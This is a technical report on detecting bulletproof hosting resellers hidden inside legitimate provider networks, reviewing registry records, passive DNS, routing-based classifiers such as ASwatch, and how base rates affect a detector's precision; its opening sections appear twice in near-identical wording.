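# Detecting bulletproof hosting resellers inside legitimate provider networks

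## Hosting resellers, address records and how a detector is scored

Bulletproof hosting is server rental whose operator knowingly allows abuse and helps customers stay online despite complaints. Customers run phishing pages, distribute malware, operate control servers for botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or, at the mild end, host pirated films. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) gives the working definition used by Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes lists of abusive internet addresses. The definition covers any hosting company that openly or tacitly avoids disconnecting spammers and cybercriminals. Tacit cases cause much of the difficulty in this field, because a company that quietly ignores complaints looks much like one that never reads them.

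Customers pay extra for hosting that tolerates abuse. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues collected prices from underground forums and sellers for their 2017 paper *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, which introduced a classifier for finding such hosts. A virtual server (a slice of a physical machine) for pirated content cost about $10 a month, while one that could run a botnet averaged $250. One seller quoted $650 for a dedicated machine with protection against Spamhaus listings.

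### Why operators stopped running their own networks

An operator who wants to be independent can own the building, the machines, the addresses and the network. Such a network is an autonomous system (AS), a network or group of networks under one routing policy, identified to other networks by a number (ASN). That number makes it easy to block. If nearly everything inside an AS is abusive, a mail service or a company firewall can refuse all of it and lose almost no legitimate traffic. Alrwais and colleagues describe operators whose entire address ranges were blocklisted. These operators then struggled to find other networks willing to connect to them, and in extreme cases lost their connections altogether. Arnold argues that owning a data centre makes matters worse, because it is slow and expensive to move once investigators know where it is.

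Reselling gets around this. A reseller rents servers and addresses from a larger company, its upstream provider, and rents them out to its own customers. Many ordinary hosting companies run reseller programmes with bulk discounts, which many honest one-person hosting businesses use. A bulletproof operator who joins one shares the provider's AS with those businesses, so blocking the whole AS would cut off many innocent people.

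The operator gives up permanence in exchange. An upstream provider that gets enough complaints may eventually throw the reseller out, and Alrwais and colleagues concede that this kind of hosting isn't strictly bulletproof. The customer buys the ability to move quickly. In three of the team's purchases from bulletproof sellers, the seller moved them to a different address block after their addresses appeared on blocklists.

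The shift seems to have gone far. Over three days in July 2016, the same team looked at 30,000 blocklisted addresses and found only 50 of them, or 0.17 percent, in networks that a public reputation score marked as bulletproof. The cutoff was the average score of the 100 worst-ranked networks. A looser cutoff would have caught more addresses, but it would have to catch far more to change the conclusion. The team also found 80.3 percent of the addresses in sub-allocations, the smaller blocks that providers carve out of their own ranges. I would put less weight on that number, since ordinary websites sit in sub-allocations too.

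## Hosting resellers, address records and how a detector is scored

Bulletproof hosting is server rental whose operator knowingly allows abuse and helps customers stay online despite complaints. The customers run phishing pages, distribute malware, operate the control servers of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or, less seriously, host pirated films. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) gives the working definition used by Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes lists of abusive internet addresses. The definition covers any hosting company that openly or tacitly avoids disconnecting spammers and cybercriminals. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from identifying tacit tolerance, because a company that reads complaints and ignores them looks a lot like one that never reads them.

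Customers pay for a host's tolerance of abuse. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a classifier for finding such hosts, reports prices collected from underground forums and from sellers. A virtual server (a slice of a physical machine) for pirated content cost about $10 a month. A virtual server that could run a botnet averaged $250, and one seller quoted $650 for a dedicated machine with protection against Spamhaus listings.

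### Why operators stopped running their own networks

An operator who wants to be independent can own the building, machines, addresses and network. Such a network is an autonomous system (AS), a network or group of networks under one routing policy, identified to other networks by a number (ASN). That number makes it easy to target. If nearly everything inside an AS is abusive, a mail service or company firewall can refuse all of its traffic and lose almost nothing legitimate. Alrwais and colleagues describe operators whose entire address ranges were blocklisted, who then struggled to find other networks willing to connect to them, and who in extreme cases lost their connections altogether. Arnold argues that owning a data centre makes matters worse, because moving is slow and expensive once investigators close in on the premises.

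A bulletproof operator can avoid this by becoming a reseller, which rents servers and addresses from a larger company, its upstream provider, and rents them on to its own customers. Large hosting companies run reseller programmes with bulk discounts, and many hosting businesses of one or a few people depend on them. An operator who joins such a programme shares the provider's AS with those businesses, so blocking the whole AS would cut off a lot of innocent people.

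In exchange, the operator accepts that an upstream provider that gets enough complaints may eventually throw the reseller out. Alrwais and colleagues concede that this kind of hosting isn't truly bulletproof. Customers pay for a quick move to new addresses. In three of the team's own purchases from bulletproof sellers, the seller moved them to a different address block after their addresses appeared on blocklists.

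The shift appears to have been well advanced by July 2016. In a three-day snapshot of 30,000 blocklisted addresses that month, the same team found only 50, or 0.17 percent, inside networks that a public reputation score marked as bulletproof. The cutoff was the average score of the 100 worst-ranked networks. A looser cutoff would have caught more, but it would have to catch very many more to change the conclusion that few of the addresses were in such networks. The team also found 80.3 percent of the addresses in sub-allocations, the smaller blocks that providers carve out of their own ranges. That figure is weaker evidence, because ordinary websites sit in sub-allocations too.

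Nine years later, Arnold reports that most of the active operators Spamhaus tracks get their servers, addresses and connectivity from separate companies, often through resellers. Operators who own everything still exist, most notably in Russia, where police put less pressure on them.

### Buying a way in

Alrwais and colleagues tested how hard it is to become a reseller by applying to two reseller programmes under a fake name and address, with a working phone number. They first registered a domain anonymously and subscribed to WHMCS, a $15-a-month package that handles sign-ups, billing and support for small hosting businesses. ColoCrossing leased them one server in the United States with a /29 (a block of 8 IP addresses) for $79 a month. Voxility charged $215 a month for one server in Europe with a /28 (16 addresses).

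Both deals took days. One provider checked the phone number by text message, and the other insisted on a call that was mostly a sales pitch. The business is clearly attractive when a botnet customer pays $250 for a single virtual server, compared with the $79.

Two purchases in 2016 are a small sample. Arnold notes that some suppliers, especially brokers who rent out addresses, have since tightened their vetting after waves of fraudulent sign-ups, but he still considers addresses affordable and easy enough to get.

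### One address block, from registry to customer

The ColoCrossing purchase left public records. A global body called IANA hands large ranges of IP addresses to five regional internet registries, including ARIN for North America and RIPE NCC for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. Each registry keeps a public record, called WHOIS, of who holds which block.

A registry first gives a large block of IP addresses to a provider. ARIN's *Reporting Reassignments* calls this a direct allocation when the provider plans to pass parts of the block on to its customers. The record for this allocation contains the provider's details but nothing about its customers or anyone further down the chain.

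Next, ColoCrossing carved out the researchers' eight addresses and registered them with ARIN. Alrwais and colleagues print part of the resulting record:

- **Block:** 198.46.154.88/29, which runs from 198.46.154.88 to 198.46.154.95
- **Name:** CC-198-46-154-88-29
- **Type:** reallocated
- **Origin AS:** 36352
- **Organization:** SERVI-139
- **Registration date:** 2 May 2016

"Reallocated" means that the recipient may divide the block among its own customers. The origin AS identifies the network that announces the addresses to the rest of the internet. SERVI-139 identifies a separate record for the researchers' front business. None of these fields would distinguish that business from an honest host or a criminal one. Voxility created a new organisation record with the same details, so one reseller appeared as two organisations, and an investigator would have to match the details to connect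 them.

If the researchers had rented the whole /29 to one customer, ARIN policy would have required another WHOIS record within seven days. Reporting is optional for smaller blocks, so a customer who rents one virtual server with one address usually doesn't appear in WHOIS, and the most specific record is the reseller's.

RIPE uses different labels for the same steps, as RIPE (2024) sets out in its address policy. Du, Fontugne and colleagues (2024), in *Sublet Your Subnet*, match them to ARIN's roughly like this:

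| Step | ARIN | RIPE | Whose details the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry to provider | Direct allocation | ALLOCATED PA | The provider's |
| Provider to reseller | Reallocation | SUB-ALLOCATED PA | The reseller's |
| Provider or reseller to end customer | Reassignment | ASSIGNED PA | The customer's, sometimes with the provider's contacts |

PA stands for "provider aggregatable", and in practice customers must return these addresses when they leave the provider. In RIPE NCC's *Address Space Status Hierarchy* (2017), an ASSIGNED PA block can sit under a sub-allocation or directly under the provider's own block. A provider that registers its reseller as an end customer therefore hides the reselling, intentionally or not.

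ARIN's reassignments are either simple or detailed. In a simple reassignment, the provider enters the customer's name as free text, which ARIN doesn't vet, and can change or delete the record at any time (ARIN, 2025). A detailed reassignment requires the customer to hold an ARIN identifier and sign an agreement, after which the customer can manage its own contact details. Since March 2020, ARIN policy has required customer contact details for detailed reassignments and reallocations, but not for simple reassignments (ARIN, 2018).

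### Who writes the record

The provider files the address records, and Alrwais and colleagues describe filing as being at the provider's discretion. ARIN's written rules allow less discretion than that. ARIN can withhold future addresses from a provider that doesn't supply its records, and in extreme cases can act against addresses the provider already holds. Providers also have a reason to file, because ARIN checks how much of their existing space they have used before granting more.

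European practice looks looser. RIPE policy requires providers to register every assignment. Yet Leo Vegoda, a co-chair of the RIPE working group on address policy, reported that more than 19,000 PA allocations had no assignments under them at the end of 2023. Denis Walker, a critic of the group's plans, replied on its mailing list that many of those holders may use the addresses themselves. In the same exchange, Marco Schmidt, who manages registration services at RIPE NCC, said the registry accepts a provider's own contact details in a customer's record if both agree. A provider can lose its membership for repeated and deliberate false entries, but the registry prefers to help members correct mistakes first.

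Since July 2024, European providers have also been able to cover many customers with a single record, provided that the purpose and contact details are the same throughout, as Dall'Ara (2024) announced for RIPE NCC in *2023-04 Policy Proposal Implemented (Add AGGREGATED-BY-LIR status for IPv4 PA assignments)*. Under RIPE policy, a provider is asked for the number of individual assignments only in an audit. Walker had predicted that providers who registered nothing before would file a couple of anonymous blocks and never update them. A detector that searches WHOIS for resellers cannot distinguish the customers in such a block.

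### What passive DNS and blocklists add

WHOIS gives the address range of a block and sometimes a name, but not what the servers do. To learn that, researchers use passive DNS, a historical record of which domain names pointed to which addresses, collected by sensors around the world that record lookups. In the database that Alrwais and colleagues used, each entry lists the number of lookups and the dates on which the sensors first and last recorded that pairing of domain and address. Researchers can also search the database by block to find the domain names that pointed into it.

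Thirteen hostnames pointed into one /28 in the team's data, all under viralmoneyraising.net and nearly all of them numbered mail servers. Several stayed in use for more than 19 months. The team concluded from these passive DNS records that the block was being used for a spam campaign, which nobody could have guessed from the WHOIS entry. However, a server that nobody reaches through a domain name leaves no record in passive DNS.

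Blocklists add evidence of abuse, mostly for single addresses or domains. Lists of whole address blocks are much rarer. Alrwais and colleagues knew of only one, Edrop, which Spamhaus staff compiled by hand and which contained just 101 blocks over nine months. A listing also doesn't show who is responsible for the abuse.

### Knowing, careless and abused hosts

If several addresses in a small company's block are on a blocklist, the company may be a bulletproof hosting reseller, which knowingly takes abusive customers' money and moves them when complaints arrive. It may instead be a careless host that doesn't vet customers or read abuse complaints. Or it may be an abused host, where a customer lied at sign-up or somebody broke into the machines. The last two aren't bulletproof hosting, but all three can produce the same bad domains, blocklist entries and sort of WHOIS record.

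Alrwais and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable way to tell blocks controlled by bulletproof operators from blocks that were just badly managed, and that their classifier sometimes flagged blocks full of machines that intruders had taken over long before. One address they bought from a bulletproof seller was in a block owned by Amazon. They didn't call that block malicious, because a single address was not enough evidence.

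The difference is what the operator knew and what it did after a complaint, and address records show neither. An advertisement on a criminal forum is much better evidence, as is a seller moving a customer to a clean address. Asking the companies involved tends not to work. Arnold describes how the data centre usually points to the firm that keeps machines there, that firm points to whoever rents the server, and the renter has only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet for the tenant. Any of them might be telling the truth, but sometimes the same people run several of these layers, and Spamhaus knows of cases in which a supplier passed police requests on to the bulletproof operator.

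### How to score a detector

In an invented example, an analyst runs a detector over 1,000 blocks, 20 of which belong to bulletproof resellers. The detector flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless blocks.

- **Recall** is the share of truly bad blocks that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90 percent.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless blocks that it wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5 percent.
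- **Precision** is the share of flagged blocks that are truly bad: 18 of 67, or about 27 percent. The remaining 73 percent is the false discovery rate.
- **The base rate** is the share of all examined blocks that are truly bad: 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent.

A detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate sounds good, and yet nearly three of every four accusations are wrong. The cause is the base rate. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

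precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same detector's precision rises to about 95 percent on a test set that is half bad and half harmless. Researchers often test on sets like that because confirmed examples are scarce.

The effect is large in real data too. Du and colleagues built a method for detecting leased addresses, which the holder rents out without providing connectivity. In their test, it caught 7,735 of 9,478 leased blocks and wrongly flagged 121 of 5,378 others. Its recall was therefore 82 percent and its precision 98 percent. But almost two-thirds of the test set was leased, while the method flagged under 7 percent of the blocks in the full scan. If the true share in the full scan were 6 percent, precision would be about 70 percent at the same error rates.

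Precision also depends on what counts as bad. If 30 of the 49 false alarms in the invented case were careless hosts with real abuse on their servers, counting them as correct would raise precision from 27 percent to 72 percent, even though the detector would have found no more bulletproof resellers.

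## Scoring whole networks: FIRE, BGP Ranking and ASwatch

An autonomous system is convenient to score because anyone can look up the addresses it announces, and one company is usually responsible for it. Some researchers score a network by counting the abuse from its addresses, while others look only at how it connects to the rest of the internet. Both approaches are suited to detecting an operator who runs the whole network, but they have trouble with resellers.

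### Counting abuse that stays online

In *FIRE* (2009), Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues wanted to find networks that criminals control or whose owners knowingly profit from criminals. Outsiders can rarely observe either, so the team looked for networks where a lot of malicious activity stays online for a long time. Honest companies also end up with phishing pages and hacked servers, but most remove them quickly. In the team's data, only 361 networks had malicious addresses that stayed up for more than ten days on average.

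FIRE collects three kinds of addresses. The team found botnet control servers by running malware in a virtual machine and recording which servers it contacted. They then kept reconnecting to those servers to see whether they were still up. To find servers that install malware through a visitor's browser, they opened links from spam on virtual machines running unpatched Windows XP. They ignored servers that hosted both the web page and the malware, because these often belonged to victims of a break-in. They took phishing pages from PhishTank, a community-run list, and revisited each one daily.

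FIRE then drops phishing servers that last less than three days and botnet control servers that last less than four. It has no minimum for the malware-installing servers, which are hard to set up and which the team treated as a sign of a rogue network in themselves. The remaining addresses go into a score:

score = 2^(−*s*/4) × (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Here *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of the network's addresses on the three lists, and *s* is the network's size in /20 blocks of 4,096 addresses. Large networks have more hacked machines simply because they have more machines, so the formula halves the score for every four /20 blocks.

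On 1 June 2009, 417 networks had at least one address left after the filtering. GigeNET, an American company with many botnet control servers, came first with a score of 42.4, and the tenth network scored 10.6. The team had no confirmed list of rogue networks to test against, so they looked for their top ten in other rankings and on security blogs, and found each one in at least one of these sources.

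Agreement with other rankings is a lenient test. LocaWeb, a Brazilian host, appeared on only one of them, in 130th place on a Google list of networks with malware servers. The other rankings also counted bad servers, so agreement with them is weak evidence of what a company knew. The top ten also included LeaseWeb and OVH, which Alrwais and colleagues later named as prominent companies with reseller programmes. A high score for such a company might reflect a real problem among its customers, but it doesn't identify the customer.

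*BGP Ranking*, a public service from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), works on the same principle. It adds up reports of compromised machines and malware control servers for each AS and ranks the networks from most to least malicious. Shue, Kalafut and Gupta did a similar count in *Abnormally Malicious Autonomous Systems and their Internet Connectivity*, using ten blocklists and their own spam data.

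Network operators were wary of acting on such rankings. In the mailing list post *"General badness" AS-based reputation system*, Evron (2011) predicted to fellow operators that internet providers would eventually use third-party scores to filter traffic at their borders, but added that his colleagues still found the idea socially unacceptable.

### Judging a network by its routes

A count of abuse reports rises only once attacks are under way, and it can't distinguish a malicious network from a legitimate one that criminals abuse. *ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) tries to avoid both weaknesses by using only routing behaviour as input, not reports of abuse.

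Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which address blocks they can deliver traffic to. Each announcement lists the chain of networks that the traffic would cross, so public archives of announcements show which networks connect to each other and when those connections change. Konte and colleagues expected criminal networks to change their connections unusually often, because their operators are trying to escape detection and disconnection.

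ASwatch looks for that restlessness in three places:

- **Upstream connections.** A network that keeps losing its upstream providers has to keep finding new ones, and the archives record each change.
- **Route lifetimes.** Routes to a criminal network tend to appear and vanish quickly.
- **Address space.** A network may announce blocks and withdraw them again, where an ordinary company would keep announcing the same ones for years.

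The evidence for the first of these came from an earlier paper, *Re-wiring Activity of Malicious Networks* (Konte and Feamster, 2012). It followed networks that the group HostExploit had reported as malicious over two years, and compared them with unreported ones. The reported networks formed and changed links with upstream providers more aggressively. This pattern stayed stable while the attacks themselves changed, which makes it more useful for a detector than the signature of any particular attack.

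In a test on known malicious networks, ASwatch caught up to 93 percent of them with a false positive rate of 5 percent. Alrwais and colleagues count only 15 confirmed cases. If the 93 percent refers to those, ASwatch caught 14 of the 15, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 68 percent to nearly 100. One more miss would have lowered the detection rate to 87 percent.

A longer comparison gave a lower figure. CIRCL, in *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015), quotes the ASwatch team's finding that ASwatch detected about 72 percent of the malicious networks observable over nearly three years, while BGP Ranking detected about 34 percent. Recall alone can't show which detector is better, because any detector catches more malicious networks if it flags more networks overall. But 34 percent is a poor result for a counting system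 on networks wholly devoted to crime, which should be its easiest targets.

### What a 5 percent error rate means across the internet

BGP Ranking had scores for about 42,000 networks when Alrwais and colleagues downloaded them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of those networks are bulletproof, and that ASwatch's best test result holds for all 42,000:

- It flags 93 of the 100 bad networks.
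- It also flags 5 percent of the 41,900 harmless ones, or 2,095.
- Precision is 93 out of 2,188, or about 4 percent.

Someone who blocked every flagged network would cut off more than 22 harmless networks for each bulletproof one. This result depends heavily on the hypothetical figure of 100 bulletproof networks. If there were 1,000, precision would be about 31 percent. With 100, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.2 percent for half of the flagged networks to be bulletproof.

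Konte and colleagues propose ASwatch as a complement to other defences, and the combination does improve precision. Suppose a count of abuse first narrows the field to 1,000 networks but keeps only 34 of the 100 bad ones, as BGP Ranking did in the three-year comparison. At the same error rates, ASwatch would then flag about 32 bad networks and 48 harmless ones, raising precision to 40 percent. However, the first step would remove two-thirds of the bad networks before ASwatch is applied.

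### Networks that hijack addresses

*Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers* (Testart, Richter and colleagues, 2019) describes a related classifier that used more data. It was built to identify networks that repeatedly announce address blocks belonging to others. BGP has no built-in check on who may announce which addresses, so traffic for a hijacked block can end up at the hijacker. Spammers use this to send mail from addresses with a clean history.

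The team read five years of emails on a network operators' mailing list and found 23 networks that members had repeatedly accused of hijacking. For comparison, they chose 217 legitimate networks, mostly members of a routing security initiative. They reconstructed the global routing table at five-minute intervals from 2014 to 2018 and calculated 52 features for each network. Hijackers tended to disappear from the table and come back, to announce address blocks from several of the five regional registries, and to announce blocks that another network was announcing at the same time. Their announcements lasted a median of 27 days, compared with 264 for the legitimate networks.

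The classifier caught all 23 hijackers but also flagged six of the 217 legitimate networks, giving it a precision of 79.3 percent. Two of the six belonged to Verisign, which protects customers from floods of junk traffic. When an attack starts, such a service announces the customer's addresses itself, filters the traffic and passes on the rest, which closely resembles hijacking. Two more had been online only briefly, and the last two were hosting companies whose erratic routing the team couldn't explain.

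Six out of 217 is a false positive rate of 2.8 percent. The team next ran the classifier on 19,103 networks that had announced at least ten blocks, and it flagged 934. At 2.8 percent, one would expect more than 500 flags even if none of those networks were hijackers. The obvious errors included 114 AS numbers that are reserved for private use and should never appear in public routes. The classifier also flagged every single-digit AS number, probably because engineers elsewhere had mistyped their router settings.

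After removing those cases and the protection services, the team had 793 networks left. Of these, 10.6 percent had appeared on a Spamhaus list of networks under criminal control, compared with 1.1 percent of the networks the classifier hadn't flagged. Testart and colleagues still warn against using the flags as they stand to filter traffic.

Jaw, Müller and colleagues, in *Serial BGP Hijackers* (2024), repeated the work with one snapshot of the routing table per day, about a fiftieth of the original data. They re-ran the original classifier and also built one of their own, with the aim of making fewer false accusations:

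| Classifier | Routing data | Precision | Recall | Networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testart and colleagues | Every five minutes, 2014–2018 | 79% | 100% | 934 of 19,103 |
| The same method, re-run by Jaw and colleagues | Once a day | 88% | 99% | – |
| Jaw and colleagues' own | Once a day, 2019–2023 | 97% | 75% | 766 of 10,622 |

The method still works well when data is lost. But the 97 percent is only partly reassuring, because hijackers make up almost a tenth of the labelled networks, while Testart and colleagues guessed that they make up less than 1 percent of all networks. Jaw and colleagues' more cautious classifier also flagged 7 percent of the networks it examined, compared with the original's 5 percent. The two studies flagged 279 networks in common.

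Even a close look at a single network may not settle whether it is a hijacker. Testart and colleagues presented AS19529 as a hijacker that their classifier discovered, and cited complaints from the holder of some of the addresses. Jaw and colleagues found that about 42 percent of its blocks overlapped with the announcements of three other networks, but that it had a customer relationship with all three, which might be an innocent explanation for the overlap. They concluded that intent is very hard to establish from routing data. Nine of the 23 original hijackers were still active at the end of 2022 and were announcing more blocks than before.

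Hijacking also differs from reselling. A hijacker doesn't have the holder's permission to use the addresses, and must announce them publicly for the traffic to arrive. A reseller pays for its addresses, and the upstream provider announces them as part of a much larger block. Alrwais and colleagues' front business needed no AS because ColoCrossing's AS was the origin for the eight addresses they rented.

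A reseller's evasive moves therefore do not appear in the data that ASwatch and the hijacker classifiers use. When a reseller responds to a complaint by moving a customer from one /28 to another inside the same provider, the provider's routes do not change. Blocks that small rarely have their own routes, because most networks ignore announcements for anything smaller than a /24.

### How a reseller disappears into a provider's score

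A counting system can detect abuse by a reseller's customers, but it divides that abuse by the provider's size, either explicitly or through a penalty like the one in FIRE.

If a reseller has 128 blocklisted addresses on a /24 of its own, half the network is listed. Inside a provider with 100,000 addresses, the same 128 raise the share of listed addresses by only 0.13 percentage points. If half a percent of the provider's other addresses are already on blocklists because of hacked websites and careless customers, the reseller moves the total from about 0.5 to about 0.6 percent, an increase that an ordinary bad week could also cause. If the reseller spreads its customers over ten such providers, it adds about 0.013 points to each.

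The difference is larger under FIRE's formula. Suppose all 128 addresses stay online long enough to count, and each is on one of the three lists. In a separate network with a single /24, they would score about 127, three times the score of the worst network of June 2009. Inside the provider with 100,000 addresses, they would add only 1.9, far below the tenth-placed network's 10.6. Removing the size penalty wouldn't help much, because the ranking would fill up with the largest internet companies, most of them there only because of their size.

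A lower threshold might flag the provider, but nobody could act on that without hurting its honest customers. Someone would still have to work out which of the 100,000 addresses belong to the reseller, and a single score for the whole network wouldn't help.

In the July 2016 count, only 50 of 30,000 blocklisted addresses were in networks marked as bulletproof, which suggests that most abuse looked like this in practice. Alrwais and colleagues used BGP Ranking's scores and classed every network below the cutoff as a legitimate provider, which overstates how clean those networks were. Some were probably fully criminal, since BGP Ranking had only 34 percent recall in the ASwatch comparison. Resellers also can't account for all of the remaining addresses, many of which may have been hacked machines or belonged to direct customers of careless hosts. Alrwais and colleagues found that the provider's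 customers managed only 43 percent of the sub-allocations involved. Blocking the worst-scoring networks would have stopped very little of the listed abuse, but the count doesn't show how much of that abuse came from resellers.

The team also checked 95 address blocks from Edrop, the hand-compiled Spamhaus list. These matched 164 blocks in WHOIS, all inside legitimate providers, and customers managed 73.7 percent of them. This is better evidence about resellers, because Spamhaus had already judged who was in control. But the sample may lean towards resellers, since Spamhaus keeps a separate list for networks it believes spammers run entirely.

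### Where network scores still work

The July 2016 figure counts addresses, and an operator's own network may have only a few hundred of them, so many such networks could exist and still make up a tiny share of the 30,000 listed addresses. The FIRE paper describes its targets as such networks, often smaller and controlled by determined adversaries. Konte and colleagues also designed ASwatch for networks devoted entirely to cybercrime, and reported that thousands of new ASes appear every year, many of them solely for that purpose.

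Alrwais and colleagues spent $1,155 on hosting from bulletproof sellers and collected 37 IP addresses, including those from free trials. Many were in blocks that a registry had allocated directly to the network's operator, in networks that scored as bulletproof, or both. Not all operators, then, had become resellers by 2016. The small networks that investigators traced in 2025 and 2026 suggest that some still prefer to have their own AS.

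A network score is also easier to act on in these cases, because cutting off the network harms few innocent customers. Bitcanal, a Portuguese web host with several AS numbers, is the best-documented example. Testart and colleagues counted 1,495 different address blocks that one of its networks announced between 2014 and 2018. At the peak in 2016, it announced about 300 at once and changed the set 2.5 times a day on average. A blog post reported in September 2014 that Bitcanal was hijacking address blocks, but its last upstream provider didn't disconnect it until July 2018. Better detection would have saved little of that time, since the evidence was already public.

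A classifier that needs a long routing history can miss very small networks. Testart and colleagues found 266 networks that were in all six of their copies of the Spamhaus list, taken over about two years. Half of them had announced too few address blocks for the classifier to examine. It flagged 50 of the remaining 133 (38 percent), or 19 percent of the full 266. Not every network on the list is a hijacker, so the classifier wouldn't be expected to flag them all. But an operator with one AS and a couple of /24s has very little routing history to analyse, so abuse per address is probably a better test for a network that small.

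The surrounding network's score is at most a hint about where to look for resellers, and Alrwais and colleagues later used it that way, as one of 14 features in their classifier.

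## Finding clusters of bad addresses inside a provider's ranges

To find a reseller inside a large provider, an analyst has to examine something smaller than the provider's whole network. In *Sweeping the IP Space*, Mahjoub (2014) described two ways he did this at OpenDNS, a company that answers DNS lookups for its customers. He looked for small networks that share an upstream provider and serve the same malware, and for small address ranges whose servers run identical software.

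### Small networks under one upstream provider

Mahjoub built a graph from public routing tables, which at the time covered more than 46,000 ASes. Each AS is a point, with an arrow to every network directly upstream of it. An AS with outgoing arrows and no incoming ones buys connectivity but has no customer networks. Mahjoub calls such networks "peripheral", and calls peripheral networks with the same upstream providers "siblings".

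In January 2014, Mahjoub found ten sibling autonomous systems (ASes) under the same two upstream networks, several of them serving the same trojan (malware disguised as something harmless). Most of the ten each announced a single address block. He scanned a random sample of 160 live addresses from the group and found one software set-up on 50 of them and another on 108. In most cases, the malware was live across a whole range before any domain name pointed there. Six weeks later, more of the siblings were serving the trojan, and one of the two upstream networks had stopped carrying their routes. Mahjoub counted more than 3,100 malware domains in all, on about 1,020 addresses, and concluded that somebody had set up the servers in bulk, across several ASes, for one campaign.

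The software and malware make this case convincing. A shared upstream provider proves very little without them. In his slides, Mahjoub lists the siblings of AS58271, a network that hosted spam and botnet control servers. The siblings included university networks and ordinary internet providers for homes and businesses. Some of these also had botnet servers, but those could have been hacked computers.

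An operator can also disappear from the graph. AS48031, which hosted fake police warnings that locked the visitor's browser, had only one upstream provider. In January 2014 AS48031 vanished from the global routing table, and the upstream provider began announcing AS48031's address blocks itself. The malicious servers stayed online. Mahjoub couldn't tell whether the upstream provider had cut off a bad customer or was hiding one. Either way, the servers now appeared in the routing table as part of a larger network, as a reseller's servers do from the start.

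### Sixteen addresses with the same software

Mahjoub's second method does not require a separate AS. Between October 2013 and February 2014, he tracked customers who rented small ranges from OVH's Canadian branch and used them for the Nuclear exploit kit, which attacks the browsers of people who visit a web page. No other sites shared these addresses. ARIN's records showed which ranges each customer had reserved, so he could use one bad address to find the rest of that customer's addresses.

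He then scanned the ranges with nmap, a free tool that tests which ports on a server accept connections and tries to identify the software behind them. One range ran from 198.50.143.64 to 198.50.143.79, a /28. Its addresses all gave the same results:

- **Port 22 (remote login):** open, OpenSSH 5.5p1 on Debian 6
- **Port 80 (websites):** open, nginx 0.7.67
- **Port 445 (Windows file sharing):** filtered, which means that something blocked the probe

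Suppose four of these addresses have already served attack pages. The other twelve have no domain names yet, so they aren't in passive DNS and probably aren't on a blocklist. But the ARIN record lists all sixteen under one customer, and the scan shows that the twelve servers have the same set-up as the four that served attack pages. The analyst can block all sixteen, then look up the customer's other ranges and scan those too.

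On 7 February 2014 the attackers moved to a Ukrainian host. Mahjoub had no customer records for it, but he flagged one of its ranges because the servers there matched one another. A week later the attackers moved to a Russian host, and on 22 February they returned to OVH, this time using addresses that had earlier hosted other content. Throughout, they kept their name servers (the machines that tell browsers which address a domain uses) on OVH ranges reserved by the same customers, so he could still follow them.

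From December 2013 to 20 March 2014, the suspicious customers reserved 86 ranges totaling 608 addresses and used 360 of them, or 59 percent, for attacks. The ranges lay in four blocks, totaling 73,728 addresses, that OVH announced to the internet. Blocking all four would have cut off about 120 other addresses for each one that the suspicious customers held.

### How far matching software can be trusted

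Mahjoub wrote that the combination of customer records and software matching predicted the next attack addresses with "practically no false positives". He published no full accuracy assessment. The paper doesn't give the number of addresses he flagged in advance, how many of those turned out to be harmless, or how many attack servers he missed. It's unclear how he would have counted the 248 reserved addresses that the customers didn't use for attacks in that period. Many were probably criminals' spare servers, which are harmless to block, but any that belonged to honest users were false positives.

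Software matching alone must produce many false positives. OpenSSH 5.5p1 and nginx 0.7.67 were the standard versions in Debian 6, a free operating system that many honest companies used. The servers at the Russian host ran the standard versions from Debian 7. Sixteen neighbouring servers with the same software probably share an administrator or were built from the same template, but sixteen servers that an honest company set up in one afternoon would match just as well.

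In a recent case, shared machine names misleadingly suggested that a single operator was behind attacks by several ransomware groups. In late 2025, attackers using the WantToCry ransomware worked from virtual machines named WIN-J9D866ESIJ2 and WIN-LIVFRVQFMKO, names that investigators had already seen in other groups' attacks. *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure* (Sophos, 2026) reports that 3,645 machines on the internet had the first name that December and 7,937 had the second. Sophos researchers rented a Windows server from an ordinary-looking hosting firm, and it came with the first name already set. They traced both names to Windows templates in VMmanager, a legitimate program that hosting companies use to create virtual machines. Every customer who chose the same template got the same name.

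Customer records protected Mahjoub against this sort of mistake, but they soon became less useful because the attackers moved to OVH's European addresses and to other European hosts, where RIPE's records gave less detail about customers. The attackers also began switching on addresses one at a time, shortly before an attack, instead of whole ranges in order. Mahjoub conceded that looking up customers might no longer work in every case, and that software matching needed support from other evidence.

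### The odds of a chance cluster

An analyst who has no known bad customer to start from can look for blocks with suspiciously many blocklisted addresses. Suppose that 0.5 percent of a provider's addresses are listed, and that each address has the same independent chance *p* of being listed. The probability that at least 4 of a given 16 are listed is then

P(4 or more of 16) = Σ C(16, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(16−*k*), summed from *k* = 4 to 16

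where C(16, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* addresses from 16. With *p* = 0.005, the answer is about 1 in a million. A provider with 100,000 such blocks should therefore have about 0.1 of them by chance. If the analyst finds 30, chance explains essentially none.

But the calculation depends on the assumption that listings are independent, and they usually aren't.

One customer may hold several addresses. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 blocks are each split among four customers with four addresses apiece. If a customer's server software has a security hole, an intruder may break into the servers at all four addresses, and all four end up on a blocklist. If this happens to 0.5 percent of the customers, any given address still has a 0.5 percent chance of being listed, but about 20 of the 1,000 blocks will have four or more listed addresses. That is roughly 200 times what the simple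 calculation gives for the whole provider, even though none of those customers is a bulletproof reseller.

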